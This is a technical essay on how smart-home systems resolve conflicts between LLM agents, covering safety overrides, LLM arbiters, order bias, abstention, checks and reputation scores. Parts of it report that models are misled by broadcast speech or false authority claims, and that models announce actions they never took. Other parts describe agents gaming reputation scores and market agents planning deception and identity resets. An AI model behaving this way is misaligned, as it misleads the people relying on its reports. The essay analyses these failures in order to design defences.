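Two out of three is the best of these rules, because it detects more fires than a single sensor and gives far fewer false alarms. But the shared causes still produce 32 false alarms, and a fourth or fifth smoke sensor wouldn't remove them. Adding a different kind of sensor might. Toast produces smoke but little heat, so requiring both smoke and a rising temperature would exclude it, but would also delay the response to a fire that smoulders for a long time before it gets hot.

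The sensors also have to stay independent until their readings are voted on. NRC guidance allows one workstation to combine the controls of several redundant safety systems only if they remain separate, isolated and independent. The seven household agents share one set of readings, so a single wrong smoke reading could make them all agree that the house is on fire, and their agreement would add no evidence beyond that reading.

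### A language model with the power to override

If the Safety agent's LLM misinterprets the situation, its command still has a valid signature and overrides the other agents' commands, so no other agent can correct the error.

Such errors are common enough to matter, at least in older models. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) tested language models on household tasks involving several devices. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had F1 scores between 85% and 89%, depending on the prompting method. Having the models reason between actions or review their earlier attempts made most of them worse at these tasks, although results on the study's own resilience tests generally stayed the same or improved. An LLM that checks its own work is therefore not a dependable safeguard. Current leading models probably make fewer mistakes, but the override would still make any mistake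 final.

Words from outside the household can also mislead the agent. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a smart home can tell a real request or emergency from television speech, text on a screen or people talking to each other. The team acted out and filmed 17 scenes. The right response was not to act in 14 of them and to act in the other three, one of which was a real fall.

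| Method | Acted wrongly (of 14) | Acted rightly (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 |
| Vision model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitration between two models | 1 | 1 |

The transcripts made the vision model less safe, since it now acted on four scenes it should have ignored. The specialist roles had the highest accuracy of any model-based method, 82%, but they blocked all 17 actions, so a program that never acts would also have scored 82%.

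Every setup with a language model missed the real fall. Failing to act can be as serious as acting wrongly for an agent with override power, because the override has nothing to enforce if the Safety agent sends no command. Asking the resident isn't always possible either. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of smart-home tests, instructs agents to ask for clarification when a request has several reasonable meanings. This is sensible for a request about a lamp, but a person who has collapsed may not be able to answer.

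The evidence is thin. Only three scenes required action, so one different decision would change the result by 33 percentage points. The vision model had 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers also wrote down what a simple, conventional detector would do in each scene instead of running one. Real detectors would miss some emergencies and ignore some false cues.

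Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that a sensitive physical sensor detects a possible fall and a language model filters out false alarms. On their own scenes, the models would have filtered out the real fall too. If the system had instead acted whenever either method detected something, the detectors would have triggered an action in all 14 scenes that required none. The paper's figure of 94% for a combination depends on an oracle, which nobody has built, that always picks the right method.

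Asking the same model several times doesn't provide independent checks either. A vote over three samples from the vision model scored exactly the same as one version of the model did alone. A model that can cancel a sensor's alarm should need evidence from another sensor to do so, such as one that detects the person walking around again.

### Limiting what an override may do

The designers of the example house could keep the Safety agent's override but attach conditions to it. A command from the agent would win automatically only if

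- sensors confirm a hazard *h* without relying on the agent's LLM, and
- the device and action are on a list *A*<sub>*h*</sub> of permitted responses to that hazard.

Any other command from the Safety agent would go to the ordinary arbiter. The list for fire could include unlocking the front door but not locking it. If the agent mistakenly sent "lock" during a fire, the command would no longer win automatically.

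The permitted actions can also depend on the strength of the evidence, for example like this:

| Evidence of fire | Actions the Safety agent may force |
|---|---|
| The agent's judgement alone | Sound an alarm, switch on lights |
| One smoke sensor at 0.3 | Also stop the fan |
| Smoke and a rapid rise in temperature | Also unlock the front door |

With smoke at 0.2 and the kitchen heating up fast, the agent could wake the residents, who could then open the door themselves. If a television programme misled the agent, it would wake the household needlessly, but the door would stay locked. A resident who can't get out of bed would need different thresholds, because helpers might need the door open before the evidence is that strong.

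TCAS has similar limits, which keep it from sending an aircraft into the ground to avoid another aircraft but leave crews without its help close to the runway. According to the Tupolev's manual, it doesn't order a faster descent below 1,450 feet, and below 900 feet in a descent it gives no orders to climb or descend.

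## A language model as arbiter

A fixed ranking lets the Health agent set the fan's speed whatever the hour and however fresh the air. A language model can take both into account. For two conflicting commands *c*₁ and *c*₂, Rangila and colleagues define LLM arbitration as

winner = *L*(*c*₁, *c*₂, *T*, *G*, *π*).

*T* stands for the current sensor readings, *G* for the residents' preferences and *π* for the agents' priorities. *L* is a call to the model, which picks the winning command and outputs a reason to be logged.

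### From question to command

The model reads and writes text, so an ordinary program has to translate in both directions. For Health's and Energy's commands to the fan, the program could send the model this information:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Option A | Fan at 80%, from Health, priority 0.9 |
| Option B | Fan at 20%, from Energy, priority 0.6 |
| Readings | Carbon dioxide 700 parts per million, time 23:10 |
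| Preferences | Quiet hours from 22:00 |

The program requires the model to reply in a fixed format, with one field for the letter and one for the reason. If the letter is B, the program looks up the Energy agent's original command and sends it to the fan. The model's text never reaches the device, so an error such as "200%" in the reason doesn't affect the fan.

The reply format has a large effect on reliability. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) had five language models schedule a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger, either through structured function calls or in free text from which a program extracted the instructions. The models scheduled all three appliances in 97% to 100% of runs with function calls, but in only 50% to 94% with free text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst with free text. In 89% of its failures with a single appliance, it made no call and wrote a fluent confirmation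 instead. An arbiter that replies in prose could likewise announce which command won without sending it to the device.

### Reasons that no ranking foresaw

When the example house was down to its last 10% of battery, the fixed ranking let Health run the fan because the air was slightly stale. A model given the battery level and the air reading can favour Energy instead, even if nobody has written a rule for that case. A designer could add one, but the next case might involve a sleeping baby or a neighbour's bonfire. Ten yes-or-no facts about a house allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations for each pair of agents. One rule can cover many of them, but a designer has to think of each rule in advance.

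*A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) gives a language model a similar role in diagnosing machine faults. A statistical classifier makes a first diagnosis from vibration measurements. An LLM then receives the measurements, charts and first diagnosis, and may overturn that diagnosis. On simulated data, the whole system's accuracy was more than 28 percentage points higher than that of the baseline models. The classifier was simple and treated measurements as independent of each other, so a better one might have left the LLM less to correct.

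### Robots that choose a winner

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) compared language models directly with a fixed ranking. Its simulations placed two to six robots on a 20-by-20 grid with 15 to 30 obstacles. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the team finished when the last robot arrived.

Each robot's language model first ranks the goals, and the robots exchange their rankings once. If several robots want the same goal, each asks its own copy of the model which robot should get it. The losers head for their next choice. If the answers differ, the robots wait one step and ask again with the candidates in reverse order. If the answers differ again, a random draw decides.

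In the control runs, the lowest-numbered robot won every conflict. Each control run started from the same goal rankings as its paired run, so any difference between the two came from how conflicts were resolved.

In the study's two-robot example, both robots want goal G.

| | Steps to G | Steps to H |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Robot 2 | 4 | 8 |

The rule gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 has to walk 8 steps to H and the team finishes after 8. Both copies of the model give G to robot 2 instead. Robot 2 reaches G in 4 steps and robot 1 reaches H in 5, so the team finishes after 5.

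The full test used 100 maps and seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model ran every map five times, and 8,511 conflicts arose in total. A trial failed if the team hadn't finished after 100 steps.

| Model | Mean steps, rule | Mean steps, LLM | Failed trials of 500, rule | Failed trials of 500, LLM | First-round agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.37 | 13.74 | 4 | 0 | 96.6% |
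| Gemma 4 12B | 14.06 | 13.78 | 3 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 15.26 | 14.26 | 8 | 4 | 90.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 16.21 | 14.77 | 7 | 1 | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.13 | 15.37 | 9 | 0 | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.16 | 17.07 | 5 | 4 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.26 | 17.36 | 1 | 0 | 60.6% |

Mean completion time fell for every model, and failed trials fell from 37 to 9. The means exclude failed trials, which probably makes the rule look better than it was, because it failed more often. The two Gemma models came close to the best possible assignment of goals, which would have averaged 13.17 steps.

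These are averages, and with every model some trials took longer than their controls. Llama 3.2 3B matched the best possible time in 135 trials, compared with 145 under the rule. Agreement also varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B's 60.6% isn't much better than chance, since 82% of the conflicts involved two robots, and two copies choosing at random would agree half the time. It needed the random draw in 16.3% of its conflicts.

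The rule was a weak baseline because it ignored distances. The models received the distances and the team's payoff for the possible choices, so in the two-robot example they only had to choose 5 steps over 8. A short program that picked the best payoff would have chosen at least as well in each conflict, and its copies would always have made the same choice. The experiment therefore shows that it helps to consider distances, but this doesn't require a language model. A model may be more useful in the fan example, where there is no agreed formula for comparing noise, stale air and electricity, but the experiment didn't test disputes of that kind.

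It also didn't test a central arbiter, since each robot's own model voted. The copies of the model sometimes disagreed, even though they had the same information about each conflict and their prompts differed only in which robot was asking. A single arbiter in a house can't disagree with itself, but its decision could also depend on a detail that shouldn't matter.

### Which command comes first

The order of the commands in the prompt is one such detail. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) built a test called WhoWins from 1,080 scenarios with contradictory instructions, such as different styles for naming the same field. They ran it on 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without extra reasoning before the answer, and scored about 1.9 million replies.

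When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the share was only 23% to 63%. The models rarely mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found a warning or a hedge in at most 2.92% of any model's replies.

An arbiter's prompt would usually contain both commands. If the program lists them in order of arrival and the model favors the first, network delay would again help decide whether the door locks, which is the problem the arbiter was meant to solve. If the program lists them by priority instead, the same preference would give the higher-ranked agent an advantage beyond its priority number.

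The WhoWins percentages don't apply directly to an arbiter, because the models had to carry out the instructions rather than judge between them. They also seldom had a good reason to prefer one naming style over another, whereas an arbiter would have a much better reason to prefer "unlock" if there were smoke in the hallway.

Studies of language models as judges come closer to an arbiter's task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of written answers in both orders. They define position bias as |*P* − 0.5|, where *P* is the proportion of comparisons won by the answer in the first position, so an unbiased judge scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, so it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Frontier models generally had less bias than small ones.

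The bias can also favour the second position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers to 908 pairs. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of just 0.041 for the same model on other material. A designer therefore has to test an arbiter on the kinds of conflict it will face.

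*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that the order in which a model sees two options matters mostly when they are close in quality. An arbiter would get many such cases, since the safety override settles some of the clearest ones first. This is partly reassuring, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal fan speeds does little harm. But options that look equally good to a model can have very different consequences.

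The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if both answers agree, and otherwise a tie. For an arbiter, the rule is

winner = *c* if *L*(*c*₁, *c*₂) = *L*(*c*₂, *c*₁) = *c*, and no winner otherwise.

If the model always picks the first option, it chooses 80% for the fan, then 20% when the options are swapped. The program detects the contradiction and passes the case to the next method, such as the record score. Swapping requires a second call but adds little delay, because the two calls can run at the same time. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which swapping raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

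Swapping the order of the options detects order bias but doesn't improve the model's judgment. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. An arbiter with the same rate would pass more than half of its cases to the next method, which would then decide most conflicts.

### Answers that vary between calls

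A model can also give different answers to the same question. How often it does so depends partly on its *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which language models acting as judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

Even 95% may be too low for a device. If the same fan dispute returns every 20 seconds, the arbiter rules on it 180 times an hour, and about nine of those rulings would differ from the usual one. The fan would change speed and then change back. The program could prevent this by keeping each ruling until a command, preference or relevant reading changes noticeably.

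Calling the model several times per decision can also help, but only against random variation. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) measured how often two differently worded prompts led to different verdicts. With one judging method, doubling the number of calls cut this rate from 18.3% to 11.0%. With another, the rate barely changed, because the wording shifted the answers in one direction.

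Repeating the same prompt can't detect position bias either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10, so their answers stayed nearly the same across repeats despite the bias.

### A closed list of choices

A closed list is stricter than Hewitt's gatekeeper, which allows any setting a device has. The program accepts only the letters it offered and treats anything else as no answer. An arbiter's list is short because it contains only the commands in dispute.

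A language model can choose a valid device that is wrong for the request. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on requests to a home and an office with different devices. Some requests were impossible because only the other building had the device. The models issued 70 commands in response to these impossible requests, and 53 of them named a real device in the wrong building. Checking the commands against a list of valid devices would not have caught those 53.

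The list therefore needs a "none of these" option. If Health and Energy propose 80% and 20% while a technician has a hand in the fan, a model that has to pick one of the two will be wrong either way.

Some models use such an option badly. Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the requests for missing devices. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for all 116 requests in that part of the test, including those it should have carried out. A single accuracy score can hide both faults, so a designer should count needless actions and needless refusals separately.

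Larger models made fewer of these mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 99.1% of the requests right. In a live test, though, someone asked that system to turn on the living-room lights whenever the living-room door opened, and it switched on every light in the house. The correct response was to report that the door had no sensor.

### Slow answers

A single call by one of S5-SHB Agent's household agents took about 0.7 to 4 seconds, and a chain of calls takes longer. *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used five LLM agents in sequence to choose defences against network attacks, with a median decision time of about 22.5 seconds. In the example house, the next round of commands would arrive before an arbiter that slow had decided on the previous one.

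The reasoning agent alone took 5.8 seconds on average, so most of the delay came from the other four agents, which tidied the input, filtered the options, wrote a plan and audited it. Ordinary code could do much of that work in milliseconds.

### Persuasive but false reasons

An arbiter that weighs reasons can be misled by false ones. Laddha and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which seven of eight models abandoned 45% to 88% of their correct trivia answers when a note from a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In other tests, a phrase such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than placing an instruction in the system message, where developers put their rules.

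The Energy agent might falsely claim that the grid operator requires the fan to run at 20%. The agent doesn't have to be malicious, because an LLM can make up such a requirement. The arbiter can't check the claim from the text alone.

The safest remedy is to leave the agents' arguments out of the prompt. The program can take readings from the sensors and preferences from the residents' settings, and pass on only the device, action and value of each command. If a grid operator's request matters, the program can fetch it from the operator. But an agent may know something relevant that no field covers. A compromise is to include such claims and label them as unverified, though the WhoWins results suggest that models don't follow labels reliably. When Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lower number wins, the models followed that rule in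 51% to 99% of the replies that chose an instruction.

Long arguments seem less dangerous than false ones when a language model is the arbiter. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 models.

The reason the arbiter gives for a command can also be misleading. In one of Jonah and colleagues' scenarios, the car had to be charged by 06:30. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stated the deadline correctly, then started the charger half an hour too late. A sensible explanation in the log is therefore weak evidence that the command was right.

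### Confidence and abstention

A model could leave a case to another method when its stated confidence falls below a threshold, but this won't work if its confidence hardly differs between easy and hard cases. In the S5-SHB Agent tests, the household agents' median confidence was 0.90 both with and without injected emergencies, and the spread was also the same.

Calibration adjusts a model's reported confidence to match how often it is right. If a model reports 0.90 on a group of cases but gets only 70% of them right, the gap is 0.20. The *expected calibration error* averages such gaps over all levels of confidence, weighted by the number of cases. Wu reduced this error by more than 75% by rescaling the confidence, again on simulated data. An arbiter in a real house would need its own set of conflicts with known right answers for calibration.

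*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the model decide only if a measure of uncertainty, *U*, is at most a threshold *t*. The designer chooses an acceptable error rate *α* and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it, then sets *t* so that the error rate among decided cases stays within these limits. Even if a fixed threshold produced no errors on the test cases, claiming an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence would require 59 decided cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A single household might take months to collect that many, and somebody would have to label them.

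Whether abstaining helps depends on what happens next. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* uses the loss

*P*(wrong) + *c* × *P*(abstain),

where a wrong decision costs 1 and an abstention costs *c*. Suppose an arbiter that always decides is wrong in 15 of 100 conflicts. With a threshold, it abstains in 30 and is wrong in 4 of the rest. The losses are 0.15 and 0.04 + 0.3*c*, so abstaining helps if *c* is below 0.37. If the fixed ranking handles those 30 cases and gets 12 wrong, *c* is 0.4, and the house ends up with 16 errors instead of 15.

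Giving the model permission to abstain may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of three LLM judges that could label evidence as conflicting. In 27 cases, a panel chose a side even though the evidence conflicted. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these cases, and in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had declined to choose. A program that makes several model calls should therefore treat even one abstention as a reason to pass the case on, at least where a mistake would be serious.

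### Checking the choice before the device acts

Like Hewitt's gatekeeper, a deterministic check tests the chosen command against fixed rules. It doesn't use the model's explanation or confidence.

Jonah and colleagues gave five language models 13 scenarios in which the cheapest schedule broke a limit or the instructions conflicted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 92% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86%, Qwen-3 in 72%, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama-3.3 in 50%. In one scenario, the house could use at most 9 kilowatts, and the car charger and dishwasher together used 9.2. GPT-4o-mini broke the limit in every run, even when the prompt stated that hard limits come before cost.

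When no valid schedule existed, Qwen-3 and Llama-3.3 sometimes invented one, in 7 and 6 runs respectively. Jonah and colleagues recommend an independent check of every schedule before any appliance starts, covering duration, deadlines, power limits and missing or duplicate commands. They didn't test the agents with that check in place.

*Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling* (2026) tested language models as arbiters. None of their 54 initial plans for a whole home passed all the checks on appliance cycles, temperature and total power. In a later test, a checker reported the errors so the models could revise their plans, and all six plans passed after two or three rounds. This is weaker evidence than six passes suggest, because two models each produced the same plan three times. One of those two plans met every limit but still cost 18.56% more than the best possible plan.

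A check on an LLM's plans can also reject nearly all of them. In the system built by Jamshidi and colleagues, agents choose from a closed list of ten defences, such as blocking known attackers or isolating part of a network. Ordinary code selects a compatible set that fits the available computing power and puts the defences in order. An LLM then turns the ordered set into a plan, and a final check compares the plan with the rules. The check rejected 496 of 500 plans in one experiment and 995 of 1,000 in another. After each rejection, the system used a simple baseline such as limiting traffic.

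The paper presents the rejections as strict enforcement, and no incompatible defences ran together. But the baseline handled about 99% of cases, so the experiments show little about how well the language models chose. The logged reasons account for only 22 and 40 of the rejections. The most common reason was the wrong activation order, even though the code had computed a correct one before the language model wrote the plan. Executing the code's selection would have avoided those errors.

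For the fan, the check could be the limit on stale air used as an acceptance test in a cascade. The check should log how many of the arbiter's choices it rejects and why. If it rejects 99 in 100, the fallback is almost always running the house, even though the design names the language model as the arbiter.

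## Scoring agents by their past performance

If a language model gives no usable answer, an arbiter can favour the agent that has done better in the past. This is the third method in the S5-SHB Agent cascade. Rangila and colleagues define an agent's *record score* as

*S* = 0.6 × *r*<sub>accept</sub> × (1 − 0.5 × *r*<sub>conflict</sub>) + 0.4 × *π*,

and the agent with the higher score wins. Here *r*<sub>accept</sub> is the share of the agent's past decisions that the system accepted, and *π* is its priority. The paper doesn't define the conflict rate *r*<sub>conflict</sub>, but it is presumably the share of the agent's decisions that conflicted with another agent's. An agent with perfect acceptance and no conflicts gets the full 0.6 for its record. If all its decisions led to conflicts, it would get 0.3. Rangila and colleagues call this machine-learning scoring, but the weights are fixed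 and the system learns only the two rates.

### How conflicts reverse the ranking

Suppose the system has accepted every command from the three agents that compete for the fan, but their conflict rates differ.

| Agent | Request | Priority | Conflict rate | Points for record | Points for priority | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Energy | 20% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
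| Climate | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Climate wins with the lowest priority of the three, and the fan runs at 50%. The fixed ranking would have run it at 80%.

With all acceptance rates at 1, the formula simplifies to *S* = 0.6 − 0.3*r*<sub>conflict</sub> + 0.4*π*. A lower-priority agent therefore wins when 0.3 times the gap in conflict rates is greater than 0.4 times the gap in priorities, or

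gap in conflict rates > 4/3 × gap in priorities.

Health's priority is 0.4 above Climate's, so Climate needs a conflict rate more than 0.53 lower. In the table it is 0.6 lower.

Two agents' conflict rates can differ by up to 1, which is enough to reverse any priority gap below 0.75. The widest default gap between two non-safety agents is 0.55, between Arbitration and Maintenance. Even if residents raise Security to its maximum of 1.0, it is only 0.6 above Maintenance. The conflict term alone can therefore reverse the ranking of any two non-safety agents. The weights of 60% and 40% make priority look more important than it is, because default priorities separate these agents' scores by at most 0.22, while the conflict term can separate them by up to 0.3.

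### What the two rates measure

S5-SHB Agent accepted almost every decision in its tests, so an agent's record depends almost entirely on its conflict rate. That rate counts every dispute against both agents, regardless of which was right.

Each dispute also lowers an agent's score more if the agent makes few decisions. In the sessions with faults, Health made 17 decisions and Security made 228. Suppose the two agents had conflicted with each other three times. Health's conflict rate would be 3/17, or 0.18, and Security's would be 3/228, or 0.01. The gap of 0.16 exceeds the 0.13 that Security needs to overtake Health. If a resident then collapsed and the two agents disagreed about unlocking the door for paramedics, Security would win under the record score and the door would stay locked, even if Health had been right in all three earlier disputes.

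An agent that often raises justified objections therefore loses authority. If Energy keeps slowing the fan while the air is bad, Health damages its own record by objecting and can protect it only by staying silent.

Engineers first used such records in systems where it makes more sense to treat disagreement as a fault. In *History-based weighted average voter*, Latif-Shabgahi, Bass and Bennett proposed a way to combine the results of redundant computer modules, giving more weight to modules with better histories. A module's history can be a count of how often it agreed with the others. If three modules are all calculating the same temperature and one keeps disagreeing with the other two, it is probably faulty. But Health and Energy are supposed to request different fan speeds, so a conflict between them doesn't show that either is faulty.

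### Winning feeds the record

If "accepted" meant that a device carried out the command, acceptance rates would differ, but each win would make the next one more likely. Suppose Energy and Climate have each had ten uncontested commands accepted. Energy scores 0.84 and Climate 0.80 because Energy has higher priority. Energy then wins ten conflicts in a row against Climate. Both now have a conflict rate of 0.5, but Energy's acceptance rate is still 1 while Climate's has fallen to 0.5. Their scores are now 0.69 and 0.43, so Energy's lead has grown from 0.04 to 0.27 although nobody has checked whether any of its commands were good.

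Checking the results of the winning commands solves only part of the problem, because the losing commands are not carried out. If the fan runs at 20%, the sensors show what happened to the air at 20%, but not what would have happened at 50%. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have come back to court.

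Learning only from the selected cases can reinforce the original choice. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a decision-maker accepts only one kind of case and sees only good outcomes from it. Retraining on those outcomes pushes the model to its most extreme permitted setting, and the decision-maker learns nothing about the cases it rejects.

A home system could get fairer evidence by choosing at random which agent wins in, say, one in ten harmless disputes over a fan, and recording the air quality, noise and power consumption. Random choice wouldn't be acceptable for the front door during a fire, so the most serious conflicts can't be tested this way.

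### Short records

A plain success rate treats one success in one attempt as equal to 100 successes in 100. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this by starting every agent at a neutral 0.5. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the score is

(*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Each new outcome adds 1 to *r* or *s*. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10 = 0.8, and another bad outcome lowers the score to 8/11 ≈ 0.73. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the outcomes so far.

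A more cautious method uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, such as the Wilson interval. The table compares both methods with the plain rate.

| Good outcomes | Plain rate | Beta score | Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | undefined | 0.50 | undefined |
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 700 of 800 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

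A designer shouldn't mix the last two columns. If new agents started at 0.5 and all others got their Wilson bound, a new agent's score would fall from 0.5 to 0.21 after its first success.

Neither method can make up for missing evidence. A house with one dangerous fire per century will almost never have a record of how its agents handle fires, so their scores will be based on how they control lamps and thermostats.

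Old evidence can also become misleading. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the existing counts by a forgetting factor *λ* before adding each new outcome. With *λ* = 0.9, the counts never total more than 10, so an agent with a long perfect record scores 11/12, or 0.92. One failure lowers that score to 0.83. Without forgetting, an agent with 1,000 successes would still score 0.998 after one failure.

Gradually forgetting old results adjusts an agent's score too slowly when its language model is replaced. The old model's successes are weak evidence of how the new one will perform, so the safest choice is to reset the score to neutral.

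Jøsang and Ismail also allow feedback to carry more weight when more is at stake, though someone has to choose the weights. Suppose an agent has set the fan well 200 times and then makes one disastrous mistake with the front door. With equal weights, it scores 201/203 = 0.99. If each fan command counts as 0.05 and the door command as 10, it scores 11/22 = 0.5.

### Records from other tasks

An agent that is good with fans may be bad with locks. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) uses the term *scope* for the purpose for which one party trusts another. The S5-SHB Agent formula has no scopes, so an agent's record with lamps counts in a dispute over the door.

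*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) compared a single score per agent with a separate score for each skill, using published results from 14 LLM agents on 168 tasks in seven apps, such as payments and music. The best agent overall succeeded in 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%. The true gain is probably smaller, because Xia and Wang picked the best agents and measured their success on the same tasks, so some may have been picked by luck.

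Separate scores leave less evidence for each skill. Xia and Wang therefore let a score borrow from related skills. If an agent has *n* attempts at the skill in question with average result *o*, and *n*′ attempts at a related skill with average *o*′, its score is

(*no* + *βn*′*o*′)/(*n* + *βn*′).

The factor *β* sets how much the borrowed evidence counts. In a simulation with very different agents and one attempt per skill, borrowing reduced the average shortfall relative to the best available agent from 0.176 to 0.107. With more attempts per skill, the advantage disappeared.

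Borrowing also creates a way to cheat. If an agent has never attempted the skill, *n* is 0, *β* and *n*′ cancel, and the score is simply *o*′. Suppose the Maintenance agent has successfully switched on one lamp and has never operated a lock. Its score for locks is 1.0, higher than that of a Security agent with 95 successes in 100 lock commands and no borrowed evidence. In Xia and Wang's test, an agent with perfect results in a note-taking app and no results in a phone app received all the phone tasks, and the shortfall rose from 0 to 0.94. A single fabricated success was enough to cause this.

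The remedy is to block borrowing until an agent has attempted the skill directly at least once. An attacker could still get around this by failing once on purpose, but it then needed 64 successes in the other app to capture the phone tasks. After two or more deliberate failures, 64 successes weren't enough.

They conclude that limiting *β* or the number of borrowed successes can't help, but this is true only because their formula has no neutral starting point. With the beta formula and *β* = 0.1, Maintenance's single lamp command would give it a lock score of (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2) = 0.52. Maintenance would need more than 180 lamp successes to pass 0.95, so a limit on borrowed evidence would work.

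### How agents can game a score

An agent can exploit the S5-SHB Agent formula to raise its score without making better decisions. If the Health agent has had 6 conflicts in 10 commands, it can send another 90 that no other agent will dispute, such as switching off lamps that are already off. Its conflict rate falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.94. An agent could also provoke disputes with a rival that makes few decisions, since each dispute would lower the rival's score more.

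LLM agents may find such tactics without being told to cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller made $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers could only rate sellers after the sale. When asked about their plans, every seller intended to exploit the end of the market, when bad ratings would no longer matter, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity.

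In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer challenged the claim and the product was worse than advertised. Misdescribed sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. The deposits made little difference to deception when the researchers added a price war. The evidence comes from five runs per condition with a model from 2024, and the sellers' goal was profit, which household agents don't earn. Still, it suggests that penalties for verified failures work better than ratings alone.

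An agent can also build a good record on small matters and then exploit it on a large one. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for weighting LLM agents in debates, addresses this by tracking recent and long-term quality separately. An agent loses weight if its recent work is worse than its earlier work or if the system has recorded suspicious behaviour. This limits repeated abuse but can't stop an agent from exploiting its record the first time.

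Outsiders who can write to the record can manipulate it directly. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system for rating AI agents on blockchains. One top rating was enough to lift the median agent above the study's trust threshold of 90. The median cost of doing this ranged from $0.0027 to $0.055, depending on the blockchain. A household system should therefore let only its own checking program update the scores.

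That program could check outcomes instead of acceptance. For instance, when Health requests 80%, it could predict that carbon dioxide will fall below 1,000 parts per million within half an hour, and the program could compare the prediction with a sensor reading. Agents might respond by making only obvious predictions, so the program would also need to check whether the air would probably have cleared anyway.

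When a language model interprets the outcomes, ordinary code can do the arithmetic. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), LLM negotiators only count cooperative and uncooperative events in a transcript, and a program calculates the beta scores. If a count is invalid and the model doesn't correct it after one request, the program leaves the evidence unchanged.

### A score for conflicting memories

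Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, combine several of these safeguards in one system. It governs data, not devices. When two agents write contradictory facts to a shared memory, it calculates a score for each claim:

Ψ = (*R* + *C* + *T*)/3.

*R* measures how recent the claim is and by default halves every 24 hours. *C* is a score for the type of evidence, multiplied by the evidence's relevance. The score ranges from 1.00 for verified user input and 0.85 for a sensor reading down to 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion. *T* is the agent's share of correct claims in that domain, such as medicine or coding. It starts at 0.5, and only externally checked outcomes can change it. The system stores agents' stated confidence but ignores it in the decision, so an agent can't win by sounding certain.

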